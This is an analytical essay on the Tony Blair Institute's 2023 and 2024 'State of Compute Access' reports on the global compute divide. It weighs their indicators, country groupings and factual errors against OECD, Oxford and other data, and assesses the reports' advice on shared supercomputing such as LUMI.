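# The Tony Blair Institute's "State of Compute Access" report on the global compute divide

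## What is the report, and how was it made?

The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* (2023) compares 55 countries' access to computing power and advises governments on how to get more of it. The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), which the former British prime minister founded, is a not-for-profit that advises political leaders, as the Asian Development Bank notes in *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*. TBI published the report on 7 December 2023 under the subtitle "How to Bridge the New Digital Divide". A second edition, covering 67 countries, followed on 18 November 2024.

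"Digital divide" has long meant the gap between people who have computers and internet access and people who do not. TBI's central claim is that access to large-scale computing power, or "compute", is becoming the basis of a new divide. TBI notes how much now depends on heavy computation, including weather forecasts, driverless cars, and the models that Moorfields Eye Hospital in London uses to predict eye disease and heart attacks. The machines that do this work are concentrated in a few countries. TBI argues that countries without them lose productivity today and the ability to innovate later. It draws a parallel with the first Industrial Revolution, which needed the whole railway system and not only the steam train.

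The report claims that a compute gap exists between countries and that it holds some of them back. TBI's data are relevant to the first claim. For the second, the institute relies mostly on examples like Moorfields, which show what compute makes possible but not how much of it a country needs within its borders.

### Chips, servers and supercomputers

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Training the model means feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its output. Using the finished model, called inference, means running new input through weights that no longer change. Both require enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, much of which can happen at the same time. An ordinary computer's central processing unit (CPU) works through a few streams of instructions very quickly. A graphics-processing unit (GPU),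 a chip first designed to draw images on screens, became the usual chip for AI because it does thousands of small calculations at once.

In February 2023, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published a guide for governments titled *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*. It cites estimates that the compute needed to train modern systems had multiplied by hundreds of thousands since 2012. A single training run takes far more compute than a single use of the model, which is called inference. But developers train a model only a few times and people use it constantly, so inference typically uses more compute over the system's lifetime. A country that never trains a large model therefore still needs compute, though it can make do with smaller and more scattered machines.

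Chips sit inside servers, the computers that do work for other computers over a network. Servers are kept in data centres, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and connections. Most users rent computing from a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which groups its data centres into cloud regions. The OECD's *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* explains that these locations can host hardware specialised for AI. People in a country without a cloud region can usually rent from one abroad, but their data then leave the country. TBI mentions researchers working on language models who must send data abroad and accept a foreign company's terms.

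A supercomputer is many processors connected closely enough to work on one problem. The best-known list of supercomputers, the TOP500, comes out twice a year and ranks machines by how fast they solve a set of linear equations, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). Owners enter their machines voluntarily, and the list does not separate machines suited to AI from the rest.

Which country leads depends on whether one counts machines or adds up their speeds. The OECD found that China had 32% of the machines on the November 2022 list and the United States had 25%. By total speed, the United States had 44% and China had 11%. Adding up speeds is also imperfect, because a single job cannot run across several supercomputers, so ten small machines are not equivalent to one big one.

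### An index that became an audit

TBI first designed the project in June 2022 and announced it on 1 December, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The announcement, *International Collaboration to Prevent the Next Digital Divide* (2022), was a guest post on the website of techUK, a British technology trade association. TBI planned a "National Compute Index" of the infrastructure, skills and regulation behind a country's access to compute. It wrote that "what gets measured is often what gets done", and wanted the indicators to act as a "warning bell" for new inequalities.

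In that post, TBI wrote that governments had accepted some duty to reduce unequal access to vaccines, and it thought they would come to have a similar duty over compute. TBI also wanted better data to identify the countries running their computers on high-emission energy, and to help find areas of cooperation for a "Digital Infrastructure and Defence Alliance", whose members would give each other guarantees on matters such as semiconductor supply. The recommendations TBI published a year later don't include the alliance. TBI also dropped the word "index" and published an audit, with an interactive "data explorer" for looking through the results.

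Tortoise Media, a British news company, and Oxford Insights, a consultancy, had already ranked countries on AI in indexes that drew on the TOP500 list of supercomputers. TBI wanted a broader measure, and later described its report as the first global benchmarking of national compute capacity. The OECD's blueprint gives some support for the idea that such a measure was needed, since it concluded that no country had sufficient data on its AI compute capacity or a targeted plan for it.

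### Two definitions of compute

TBI defines compute as "the ability to store, process and transfer data at scale". The definition includes GPUs and CPUs, the software that makes specialised chips usable, and the servers and cooling equipment of data centres. It covers public and private machines, and both classical and quantum computers (experimental machines that calculate with quantum states). The World Bank later adopted the definition in a publication on AI.

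The OECD uses a narrower term, "AI compute", which its blueprint defines as "one or more stacks of hardware and software" that support specialised AI work efficiently. A stack is a set of layers that must work together, such as processors, memory, storage, networking and software. The efficiency requirement excludes an ordinary office server, which can run a small AI model but takes far more time and energy than a GPU cluster. The OECD uses "compute" alone for general-purpose machines and asks governments to measure the two separately.

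AI computing is hard to measure separately because the same data centre can process a bank's payment records in the morning and train a model at night. The OECD could find only a few estimates of AI's share of computing, and they were low. Machine learning accounted for less than 15% of Google's energy use in 2019–21, and one large cloud provider estimated that its business customers spent 7–10% of their computing budgets on AI. These figures predate the AI investment boom and must be higher now. But they describe the period when TBI was designing its framework, so a count of all servers at that time would have mostly counted machines doing something other than AI.

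TBI says in the report that it chose the broader concept deliberately. The choice makes sense for a government that also wants compute for online tax returns and weather models. It fits less well with the report's opening pages, which present compute mainly as the foundation of the AI revolution.

TBI and the OECD differ less on the conditions surrounding compute than their definitions suggest. Like TBI, the OECD tells governments to look at skills, laws, electricity grids and supply chains. It sorts its advice under capacity (how much compute there is and who uses it), effectiveness (whether people can use it well) and resilience (whether it is secure and sustainable). TBI puts hardware and conditions together in one framework, as parts of a "compute ecosystem". Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, contributed to the OECD's blueprint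 and sat on TBI's steering committee, alongside academics and employees of technology companies.

The OECD also wants each country to work out how much AI compute it has, how much it needs, and how it compares with others. TBI's audit mainly addresses the comparison. A government can't learn from a gap between countries whether its own has enough compute, because a country far behind the United States may have enough for its purposes and one near the top may have too little.

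### What Omdia counted

TBI commissioned the technology research firm Omdia to audit the 55 countries on 25 indicators in seven categories, which would give up to 1,375 figures.

| What the audit compares | Why it matters for compute |
|---|---|
| Servers in data centres, and growth in revenue from them | Raw capacity and its direction |
| Supercomputers | Capacity for the hardest scientific problems |
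| Amazon, Google and Microsoft services for parallel computing inside the country | Local rental of machines suited to AI |
| Cloud and colocation data centres (in the latter, companies rent space for their own servers) | Room for more servers |
| Power outages per year | An outage can stop an entire data centre |
| Landing points of subsea cables, and internet exchange points | Connections to the rest of the world |
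| Training programmes from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft | People who can run the machines |
| Investment in quantum computing | Position in a possible next generation of machines |
| Incentives for research and development | Longer-term growth |

Some of these indicators measure what a country already has, some measure spending, and some are forecasts. In the second edition, for instance, the indicator for data-centre investment counts the megawatts that companies have announced for the next three years. Surprisingly, GPUs are almost absent. TBI gives figures for individual buyers, such as Meta, Microsoft and the British government, but no country-by-country count in its main text.

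The list is so varied because TBI thinks of compute as a building in which each storey of infrastructure supports the next. Electricity and internet connections are at the bottom. Data centres need both, cloud services need data centres, and all of it needs trained people. A government that invests in the upper storeys first may therefore waste its money. TBI thinks Morocco, for example, would progress faster if it matched its spending on hardware with data centres. The report concludes that a supercomputer may bring a short-term gain in reputation, but stabilising the power supply will bring greater returns in the long run.

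Servers need electricity, but TBI doesn't provide enough support for putting investment in the grid ahead of investment in servers. The institute reports that countries with unreliable grids also do worse on most other drivers of compute capacity. Much of this correlation could come from income, since poor countries tend to have both frequent blackouts and few data centres. Showing that a dollar spent on the grid yields more compute than a dollar spent on servers would require estimates of both returns, and the report contains neither.

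### No published overall score

Neither edition gives an overall score or a set of weights for the 25 indicators in its main text. TBI refers readers to a methodology annex and the data explorer for details, so it is unclear from the main text whether TBI combines the indicators into one number. Some passages suggest that it does some scoring. In 2023, TBI writes that sub-Saharan Africa "scores lowest" in the explorer on critical AI infrastructure. In 2024, it writes that Poland has risen three places to 14th, overtaking Brazil and Australia, but does not specify the ranking. Its other rankings mostly cover one indicator at a time, such as the number of servers.

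A country's rank on a composite score would depend on the weights. Such a score is normally calculated by putting each indicator on a common scale, multiplying it by a number expressing its importance, and adding up the results. In the 2023 edition, Finland had more supercomputing speed per person than any other country, yet TBI also names it among the digitally advanced countries that struggle to get training programmes. Finland would therefore be a leader if the score weighted supercomputers heavily, but would drop if it weighted training heavily.

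TBI sorts countries into groups such as "Accelerators" and "Rising Giants", based on their strengths and likely paths, rather than ranking them. The main text gives no numerical thresholds for membership, so readers cannot tell from it why a country is in one group rather than another.

### The 2024 revision

For the second edition, the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024*, Omdia added 12 countries: Angola, Chile, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Malaysia, Mozambique, Peru, the Philippines, Tunisia, Turkey and Vietnam. All but Turkey are in Africa, Latin America or Asia outside the Middle East, so the sample is less tilted towards rich countries than before.

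TBI also dropped seven indicators, on the grounds that they either moved closely with others or did little to drive compute. It added four:

- growth in the number of servers, as a five-year compound annual rate
- demand for AI skills
- availability of clean energy
- energy independence, which it charts as imports' share of total energy demand (a negative figure means that the country exports more than it imports)

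That leaves 22 indicators, by subtraction. Two of the four new indicators are about energy, a sign of how far concern had shifted from buying chips to powering them.

TBI used the server-growth indicator to build a new measure, the "server consolidation ratio", which divides forecast growth in server revenue by forecast growth in the number of servers. If revenue grows by 30% a year and the number of servers by 3%, the ratio is ten, and the country is buying relatively few but expensive machines, probably ones built for AI. TBI puts Switzerland, Ireland and the Netherlands above ten and the United Kingdom at 3.11. The ratio is useful but can mislead when growth is low. If revenue grows by 2% and server numbers by 0.1%, the ratio is 20, which wrongly suggests that a stagnant market is modernising.

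These changes make the editions harder to compare. For example, three of the new countries are in sub-Saharan Africa, and TBI does not state in its main text whether it kept the list of countries constant when it calculated regional growth. It is safer to compare a single country across editions on an indicator that was kept.

No third edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the audit's most recent figures are two years old. Some, including the comparison of clean energy in Europe, stop at 2023. TBI has kept publishing other work on the subject. The news site Sifted covered its July 2025 report on Britain's AI infrastructure in *UK needs ‘urgent’ AI overhaul to compete, Blair Institute warns* (2025), and the ADB lists a TBI paper called *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* under February 2026.

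## What did it find, and does the picture hold up?

In 2023 the United States had 29.3 million servers in its data centres and China had 15.8 million, far more than any other country, according to the Tony Blair Institute. The United Kingdom, which ranked third a year later, had 2.95 million.

TBI also checked where Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out machines for parallel computing, the kind that AI models require. All three companies offered this inside 23% of the 55 countries, or about 13, and none did in 47%, or about 26. The first figure is hard to reconcile with TBI's statement in the same edition that Australia and South Korea are the only countries where every major international cloud company offers services optimised for AI. Both can be true if TBI counts a fourth company as "major", perhaps a Chinese one, but TBI doesn't explain this in the main text.

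Some other gaps were even larger. Singapore had 100 times as many servers per person as India. Meta bought 30 times as many H100s, then the leading AI chip, as the British government did for its new national research facility.

### Seven groups of countries

The 2023 edition sorts countries into seven groups and names 31 of the 55 as examples.

| Group | Examples | What TBI thinks they share |
|---|---|---|
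| Global Leaders | China, United States | Far more raw capacity than anyone else |
| Established Powers | Canada, France, Germany, Japan, United Kingdom | A long record of investment in conventional computing and supercomputers |
| Accelerators | Ireland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Singapore, Switzerland | The most servers per person |
| Specialists | Australia, Finland, Italy, South Korea | Good supercomputers and parallel computing |
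| Rising Giants | Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa | Very fast server growth, with the state in a central role |
| Nascent | Greece, Poland, Rwanda, Thailand | Growing investment in data centres, but too few trained people |
| Emerging | Ethiopia, Ghana, Hungary, Romania | Fast growth from an even lower base, and very unstable power grids |

Accelerators stand out for servers per person and Rising Giants for growth. A country can do well on both measures, so the groups are not ordered from lowest to highest.

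The bottom group is the least convincing because it includes Hungary and Romania alongside Ethiopia, and the report attributes unstable grids to the whole group. A year later, TBI said Romania's clean energy and energy exports made it a good place for data centres, and mentioned a potential $2 billion investment from Google. The two passages don't strictly contradict each other, since a clean grid can still be unreliable, but an investor would draw opposite conclusions from them.

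### Is the divide growing?

In the 2024 edition, TBI calls the divide "stark and growing". Europe and North America had 60% of the world's servers and 17% of its people, or about seven times as many servers per person as the rest of the world. The whole of sub-Saharan Africa had about as many servers as Spain. Its countries averaged 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America.

That gap is stark, but these numbers describe a single year, so they can't show that it is growing, and the trend in server numbers suggested it was narrowing. Sub-Saharan Africa's total rose by 25.8%. Among the 20 countries with the most servers, numbers grew by no more than 8% in any rich country, but by 12–17% in India, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia. Japan lost 200,000 servers, and China's total fell too.

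TBI's best evidence that the gap is widening comes from data centres that have been announced but not yet built. Companies had announced 5,796 megawatts (MW) of new data centres in the United States over the next three years, more than double the figure a year earlier. All the other countries in the study except China had 4,141 MW between them. The executive summary describes the American lead as capacity "built" in the past 12 months, but the chapter with the figures describes it as announced. Announced capacity may be delayed or never built, since TBI itself reports that local protests often lead to cancellations and that grid connections can take years. The comparison also leaves out China, the United States' only serious rival, because its plans have become too opaque to count.

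The audit's forecasts can also change quickly. Mexico's servers increased by 39.6% in a year, but the forecast for annual growth in its server revenue over the next five years fell from 25% to 3%. TBI attributes the lower forecast partly to Amazon, Microsoft and Google shifting from building general-purpose sites abroad to building AI clusters at home.

### Fewer servers, more computing

TBI argues that its server figures, which could suggest the gap is closing, are misleading. Countries with mature data centres are short of space and power, so they replace many ordinary servers with a few powerful ones built for AI. An executive at the chipmaker AMD said that some customers had consolidated 15 servers into three. TBI concludes that the number of servers will become a less useful indicator, and that buying fewer may even be a sign of strength.

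Later data support this. An old machine that stores email and a new one full of GPUs each add one to a server count. But the industry now sells AI hardware by the rack, a cabinet of connected machines, and one Nvidia NVL72 rack contains 72 GPUs, as the State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) notes. TechTarget's *Cloud and Data Center Market Snapshot February 2026* (2026) forecast that companies would ship 71,000 racks with a capacity above 100 kilowatts this year, most of them NVL72s.

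The American lead looks much larger when measured by spending instead of the number of servers. In the first quarter of 2026, the United States accounted for $79.6 billion of server sales, or 64.9% of the world total, and China for $19.2 billion, according to Seminara and Fernandez (2026) of the research firm IDC. That is a ratio of about four to one, compared with less than two to one in TBI's 2023 server count. The comparison is rough because TBI counted all the servers in place, while IDC measured one quarter's purchases.

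The IDC figures also show that whether the divide is growing depends on whether it is measured in relative or absolute terms. Western Europe and China were catching up in percentage terms, with sales rising over the year by 80.6% and 30.9%, compared with 24.1% in the United States. But the United States started so far ahead that its quarterly sales still rose by about $15 billion, compared with $4.5 billion in China and $3.4 billion in Western Europe.

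### The consolidation ratio doesn't track upgrading

TBI tries to measure the move to better machines with its server consolidation ratio, which divides the forecast growth in server revenue by the forecast growth in server numbers. This doesn't work, as a hypothetical example shows.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in server revenue | 12% | 24% |
| Annual growth in number of servers | 1% | 12% |
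| Consolidation ratio | 12 | 2 |
| Rise in revenue per server over five years | 68% | 66% |

After five years, country A's revenue has grown to 1.12⁵ = 1.76 times its starting level and its number of servers to 1.01⁵ = 1.05 times, so revenue per server is 1.68 times as high. For country B, the same calculation gives 2.93 / 1.76 = 1.66. The two countries upgrade at almost the same speed, but A's ratio of revenue growth to server growth is six times B's.

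Dividing the growth factors instead of the growth rates fixes this. Revenue per server then rises 10.9% a year for A (1.12 / 1.01) and 10.7% for B (1.24 / 1.12).

TBI draws some strong conclusions from the ratio. It writes that Switzerland is upgrading its data centres three times faster than Sweden, but this doesn't follow if the claim rests on comparing their ratios. TBI also uses the ratio to explain why server numbers fell in Japan and the United Kingdom. Japan has a ratio of 3.75, and TBI thinks its lost servers probably reflect consolidation. The United Kingdom has a ratio of 3.11, and TBI thinks consolidation is less likely there and blames slow building and the planning system. The two ratios are too close to support opposite explanations. They are also forecasts for the next five years, whereas the fall in server numbers had already happened.

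TBI may still be right about British planning, and it has better evidence than the ratio. It reports that Britain installed 127 MW of data-centre capacity in 2024, compared with 274 MW in Germany and 428 MW in India, and that many operators complain about the planning system.

### Some of the numbers are wrong

In the 2023 edition, TBI writes that the American government earmarked $210 billion for research and development that year, "including more than $100 billion for the National Science Foundation". The $100 billion figure is about ten times too high. The foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, says it received $9.88 billion for 2023. The president requested $11.3 billion for 2024, according to the White House's *National Science Foundation*.

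The mistake probably comes from the White House's *Research and Development* (2023), a chapter of the 2024 budget proposal. It requests $209.7 billion for federal research and development, including $101.2 billion for basic and applied research across all agencies. TBI seems to have assigned the $101.2 billion to a single agency. Even the correct total is a poor measure of spending on computing, because the money also pays for work on cancer, climate and pandemics.

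TBI also values the semiconductor market at $1.4 trillion, but its source, McKinsey's *The semiconductor decade*, put sales at about $600 billion in 2021 and expected $1 trillion by 2030. Actual sales in 2023 were $526.8 billion, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Sales Decrease 8.2% in 2023; Market Rebounds Late in Year* (2024), so TBI's figure was nearly three times actual sales when it appeared. Annual sales first passed $1 trillion in August 2026, according to Evertiq's *Global chip sales top $1 trillion in first eight months of 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026) reports that the latest industry estimate for the whole of 2026 is $1.8 trillion, which would be the first annual total above TBI's figure.

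The 2024 edition has a more obvious slip. TBI gives the capacity of a planned data centre in Tokyo as "3.63-million MW", over 600 times the combined capacity of all the data centres it counts as planned in the United States.

None of these three errors comes from the audit of countries, so they don't change how the countries compare. But they suggest that nobody checked the surrounding text very carefully.

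The figures for Malaysia bear more directly on the audit. TBI gives the country's new data-centre capacity as 210 MW in one passage and 185 MW in another. One figure may include projects still under construction, but TBI doesn't explain the difference. Its main point holds with either figure, since even 185 MW is more than the United Kingdom, Finland or Singapore added.

### Poland's sudden rise

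In 2023 TBI classed Poland as "Nascent", its term for countries in the very early stages of compute development. In 2024 it described a "meteoric economic revolution" and reported that Poland had risen to 14th place.

If Poland rose three places to 14th, it was 17th in 2023. That put it in the top third of the 55 countries when TBI was presenting it as a beginner. Most of its apparent leap therefore comes from comparing the "beginner" label in 2023 with its later rank of 14th.

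Poland's rise of three places may well reflect real progress. The country added five machines to the TOP500, and the data-centre operator Atman raised $345 million to expand a campus that will hold 50,000 servers. The 12 countries that TBI added in 2024 can't explain the rise, because adding countries to a ranking can't move an existing one up.

But it is unclear what Poland is 14th in. It could be ranked by number of servers, as Finland is in the same chapter, or by an overall score. If it is an overall score, Poland could have moved up just because TBI replaced seven indicators with four.

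### The supercomputers that don't appear

TBI's supercomputer figures have a different weakness, because they cover only machines that owners voluntarily enter in the TOP500 list. The 2024 edition reports that American machines on the list gained more speed in a year than those of all other countries combined. But TBI acknowledges that China refuses to declare its new supercomputers, which makes the true balance hard to verify.

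Most companies' AI clusters are missing from the list too. TBI notes that Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in 122 days, would have 2.5 times as many GPUs as Frontier, then the top American machine on the list. Researchers can try to fill the gap, but only with weaker data. The State of AI Report, which counts Nvidia GPUs by owner up to October 2026, has exact published numbers for national supercomputers, but for large companies it mostly has to use estimates and announced plans.

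In 2025, researchers including staff of Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the resources behind AI, published a dataset of about 500 public and private AI supercomputers. The United States had about 75% of the total performance and China 15%. Companies owned about 80% of the total, up from 40% in 2019. On the TOP500 of November 2022, the United States had only 44% of the speed. Some of the difference comes from the later date, but company clusters clearly matter a great deal. The dataset covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI supercomputing.

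### Counting AI chips instead of servers

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins at the University of Oxford, measured something much narrower than TBI did. In October 2023 the researchers checked the websites and customer interfaces of six cloud companies, three American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) and three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). For each cloud region, they recorded whether customers could rent Nvidia's main AI chips (the V100 of 2017, the A100 of 2020 or the H100 of 2023). They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Only 101 regions, in 30 countries, had any of these chips.

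They then divided the world into three parts. "Compute North" countries have A100s or H100s, which are suitable for training AI models. "Compute South" countries have only V100s, which are better suited to running finished models. Every other country is in the "Compute Desert", with no AI chips for rent from these companies. The 31 countries that TBI uses as examples fall into these categories as follows:

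| TBI group | Compute North | Compute South | Compute Desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Leaders | China, United States | – | – |
| Established Powers | Canada, France, Germany, Japan, United Kingdom | – | – |
| Accelerators | Ireland, Netherlands, Singapore | Switzerland | Luxembourg |
| Specialists | Australia, Italy, South Korea | – | Finland |
| Rising Giants | India | Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Africa | Nigeria |
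| Nascent | – | Thailand | Greece, Poland, Rwanda |
| Emerging | – | – | Ethiopia, Ghana, Hungary, Romania |

The two studies agree on the countries with the most and least compute, but the Rising Giants, in the middle, look much weaker in the Oxford census. Although their server numbers were growing fast, only India among them had a cloud region with chips suitable for training.

Of the two leaders in the census, China had more regions with AI chips, 27 against 22 for the United States. But 18 of the American regions had A100s, compared with nine in China, and eight had H100s, compared with none in China. American export controls, which block sales of these chips to China, explain much of that difference.

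Finland's place in the Desert shows the limits of the method. The country hosts LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs, but the census leaves out supercomputers, private clusters and Google's own AI chips. It also doesn't record quantity, so a region with a handful of A100s counts the same as one with thousands. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, who generally thought that American regions had more chips of each type. If so, the real gap is wider than the census suggests.

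More basically, the location of a chip is not the same as access to it, which is a problem for TBI's work as well. One expert pointed out that few customers do groundbreaking AI development, so cloud companies gain little by spreading their best chips across many locations. Developers elsewhere can usually send their training jobs to the United States without much loss of performance. Distance matters more for services such as voice assistants, where users notice a delay. A Polish startup may therefore have better access to compute than Poland's place in the Desert suggests, if it can afford to rent the chips and is allowed to send its data abroad.

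The OECD now publishes a similar count, but of availability zones, the separate sites that make up a cloud region. It sorts GPUs into four tiers and classes each zone by the best chip it offers, with a fifth category for zones that have no GPUs. Counting zones gives larger regions more weight than the Oxford method does, but it still treats a zone with one top chip like a zone full of them. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* presents the count as a response to governments that call compute a strategic asset without tracking where it is.

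### Who runs the data centres?

The Oxford team's later study, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wú, 2025), covered nine cloud companies with about 70% of the market. It looked at who owns the data centres and who supplies the chips, as well as where the machines are. According to a summary by Deloitte, a consultancy, 34 countries host some public AI compute, 24 have enough for training, and American and Chinese companies manage 90% of that compute.

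In the 2023 census, the equivalent numbers of countries were 30 and 17. Some of the seven additional countries that can train models probably gained that ability in under two years, but adding three cloud companies to the sample can also raise the count without any new chips being installed.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines ownership by recording who operates each of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by value. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects and 5% of the value, and domestic operators outside those two countries accounted for 10% of the projects and 11% of the value.

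The researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects and 36% of the value. Excluding those projects, the American share rises to about three-quarters of the remaining value. American companies operate from 48% to 84% of the sample by value, depending on who runs the unidentified sites.

The sample has other problems. The researchers began by asking an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", a question likely to turn up projects that governments like to publicise. They also used investment as a proxy for computing power, although land and labour cost more in some countries than in others. And they warn that they probably undercount Chinese operators.

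They criticise TBI's audit for assuming that a country controls whatever is within its borders. This is a fair criticism of the indicators, which credit an Amazon data centre in Ireland to Ireland, but less fair of the text. Both editions discuss the power of the big cloud companies at length, and the 2024 edition warns that American law can apply to data these companies store abroad.

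## What does it tell governments to build, and has that advice worked?

The Tony Blair Institute gives different advice to countries with little compute and countries that already have a lot, but it tells both to stop competing for hardware individually and to share more of it.

### Advice to countries with little compute

TBI wants these governments to start by having one agency assess the country's compute and needs. The agency would then draw up a plan that includes quick fixes, such as renting from a cloud company, and longer-term investments. TBI says few leaders know what compute they have or will need, so they can't tell which investment would help most. In 2023 it thought the United Kingdom was the only country that had comprehensively reviewed its capacity.

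TBI also wants governments to stabilise the power supply before they buy a supercomputer. But the 2024 edition describes ways to power data centres where the grid is unreliable. Nigeria is trying out solar panels with batteries and data centres next to solar plants, and Microsoft planned a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya. A country could therefore have a working data centre before it has a reliable grid, although the homes and offices that use its services would still have blackouts.

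TBI also wants governments to train people to run data centres. A medium-sized 12 MW data centre needs only about 20 staff, but TBI reports that 42% of operators struggle to keep theirs. It argues that skills shortages push governments towards the big cloud companies, and that graduates who have no machines to work on tend to leave the country. If so, training people without also providing hardware may mostly help the countries they move to.

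Finally, TBI advises neighbouring countries to pool their machines, as European states do through EuroHPC. It thinks countries that buy alone often end up with "partial systems that never quite deliver". A group can afford a bigger machine, each member pays less, and a larger market gives private companies more reason to invest.

### Advice to countries with a lot of compute

Rich countries have the machines, but many researchers and startups there can't get time on them. TBI therefore tells governments to build public compute together with AI companies. In an earlier paper, it called for a British cluster of 30,000 GPUs. It also suggests giving domestic venture-capital firms preferential access, so that they can offer computing time in their deals with startups. That would get computing time to startups quickly, but it would also let private investors use a public resource to negotiate better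 terms for themselves.

TBI wants governments to make access to compute conditional on responsible practice. It worries that more computing power makes it easier to launch cyberattacks, create biological agents, spread disinformation or build AI systems that don't do what their developers intended. A government that owns the machines can turn away developers who don't take precautions.

However, conditions on public compute only affect developers who need it. They can change how universities and startups work, but they give a government little leverage over the companies that build the most powerful models, because companies like Meta buy their own machines.

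TBI's last piece of advice to these countries is to share quantum computers. It writes that a quantum version of EuroHPC "could be the future of the industry". It thinks advances in quantum computing could upend the field, and it wants quantum and supercomputing teams, which mostly work separately, to come together under shared bodies.

### How eleven countries share one supercomputer

LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, is the best example of the sharing TBI has in mind. EuroHPC owns half of LUMI's computing time and a group of countries owns the other half, according to UT HPC, the University of Tartu's computing centre in Estonia. Lappalainen explains in *LUMI for Business* that countries receive time in proportion to what they invested. Researchers from anywhere in Europe can apply for EuroHPC's half, and peer reviewers choose among the proposals. Each country distributes its share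 by its own rules, as if it were an extension of its national machines.

An Estonian researcher can therefore apply for part of either Estonia's share or EuroHPC's half, according to LUMI's *Users in Estonia*. Estonian companies can apply too. Estonia gets access to one of Europe's fastest machines without having to house, power or staff it.

The Czech share of LUMI, for example, is more than 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, according to IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre. That equals about 250 GPUs running around the clock, or 2% of LUMI's 11,912. A Czech cluster of 250 GPUs would provide as many hours, but it could not run a job that needs 2,000 GPUs at once. On LUMI, a Czech team can run such a job for a short time and let others use the machine afterwards.

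Sharing also seems cheap. The Flemish supercomputing centre, VSC (2020), expected a €3.5 million investment in LUMI to at least double the computing capacity available to Flanders for five years, at a much lower cost than owning the machines. Norway is paying €20.4 million towards LUMI's successor, LUMI-AI. Its share will provide more computing power than Olivia, the country's most powerful supercomputer, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026). Both capacity estimates are forecasts by organisations that take part in the project.

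Demand for LUMI has been high. CSC, the Finnish centre that hosts it, counts nearly 7,000 users and 140 million GPU-hours so far. This is only weak evidence that LUMI is worth its cost, since researchers will readily use free computing time.

The 2024 edition of "State of Compute Access" wrongly states that Finland shares the LUMI supercomputer with seven other countries and that 20% of its capacity is for Finnish companies. The LUMI consortium lists ten other countries, and companies from any of them can apply for the 20%. The second error matters more, because other countries would have much less reason to join if that share were reserved for Finnish companies.

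Six of the eleven members, including Estonia, liked the arrangement enough to repeat it. In August 2026 EuroHPC signed a €387.8 million contract for LUMI-AI, and it will split the cost equally with the six countries, according to CSC's *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*. The machine should open in 2027 with ten times LUMI's AI capacity and a link to a quantum computer, according to UT HPC's *Estonia Secures Continued Access to World-Class Supercomputing Through Next-Generation LUMI* (2026). EuroHPC JU (2026) intends it primarily for startups and smaller companies, which is close to what TBI recommended.

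### Sharing is harder without the EU

A shared supercomputer has to be in one country, so users in the others must send their data across a border. TBI acknowledges that many African countries heavily restrict such transfers. If the law forbids a health ministry to send patient records abroad, the ministry can't use a supercomputer in a neighbouring country to analyse them. The countries sharing the machine must also trust the host not to look at their data or cut off their access in a dispute.

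EuroHPC avoided most of these problems because the EU already had common data-protection law, courts to settle disputes and a budget that could pay for half of each machine. A group of poorer neighbouring countries would have to create much of this first, so following TBI's advice to copy EuroHPC would take far more than a joint purchase.

TBI suggests that such countries agree on legal "corridors" for data. It points out that Ukraine quickly moved its data to the cloud when Russia invaded. This shows that governments can change these rules fast, though few will have such a strong reason. It would be easier to start with work that uses little personal data, such as weather forecasting or materials science. TBI also mentions a looser arrangement, a task force that could give South-East Asian countries access to Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer.

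### What governments have built since

Public compute has grown a lot since TBI's first edition, but Britain's progress was uneven. In 2024 a new government cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a large supercomputer in Edinburgh. *Computing Commons*, a study by Davies and Vipra (2025) for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, describes how researchers and companies protested and the government soon renewed its commitment. In its Compute Roadmap of July 2025, the government promised to expand the AI Research Resource, its network of public AI supercomputers, twentyfold by 2030. The largest machine in the network was then Isambard-AI in Bristol, which had 5,448 GPUs, less than a fifth of the 30,000 that TBI had asked for.

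The EU is building "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with support for startups. The LUMI-AI contract was the sixth that EuroHPC signed for these factories, according to The Next Web's *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*. Much larger "gigafactories" are supposed to follow. Eighteen member states and the European Commission plan to buy €10 billion of computing services from up to seven of them, according to ERR News' *Estonia eyes €20 million share of EU's €10 billion AI computing drive*. Bids were due in November 2026. The organisers expect contracts in early 2027 and the first data centres within 18 months of signing, so the first may not open until the second half of 2028.

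Estonia plans to spend up to €20 million on these services, but only with a consortium that sets up a branch of its data centre in Estonia. It now wants some machines at home, even though it is TBI's favourite example of a country that relies on a shared machine abroad.

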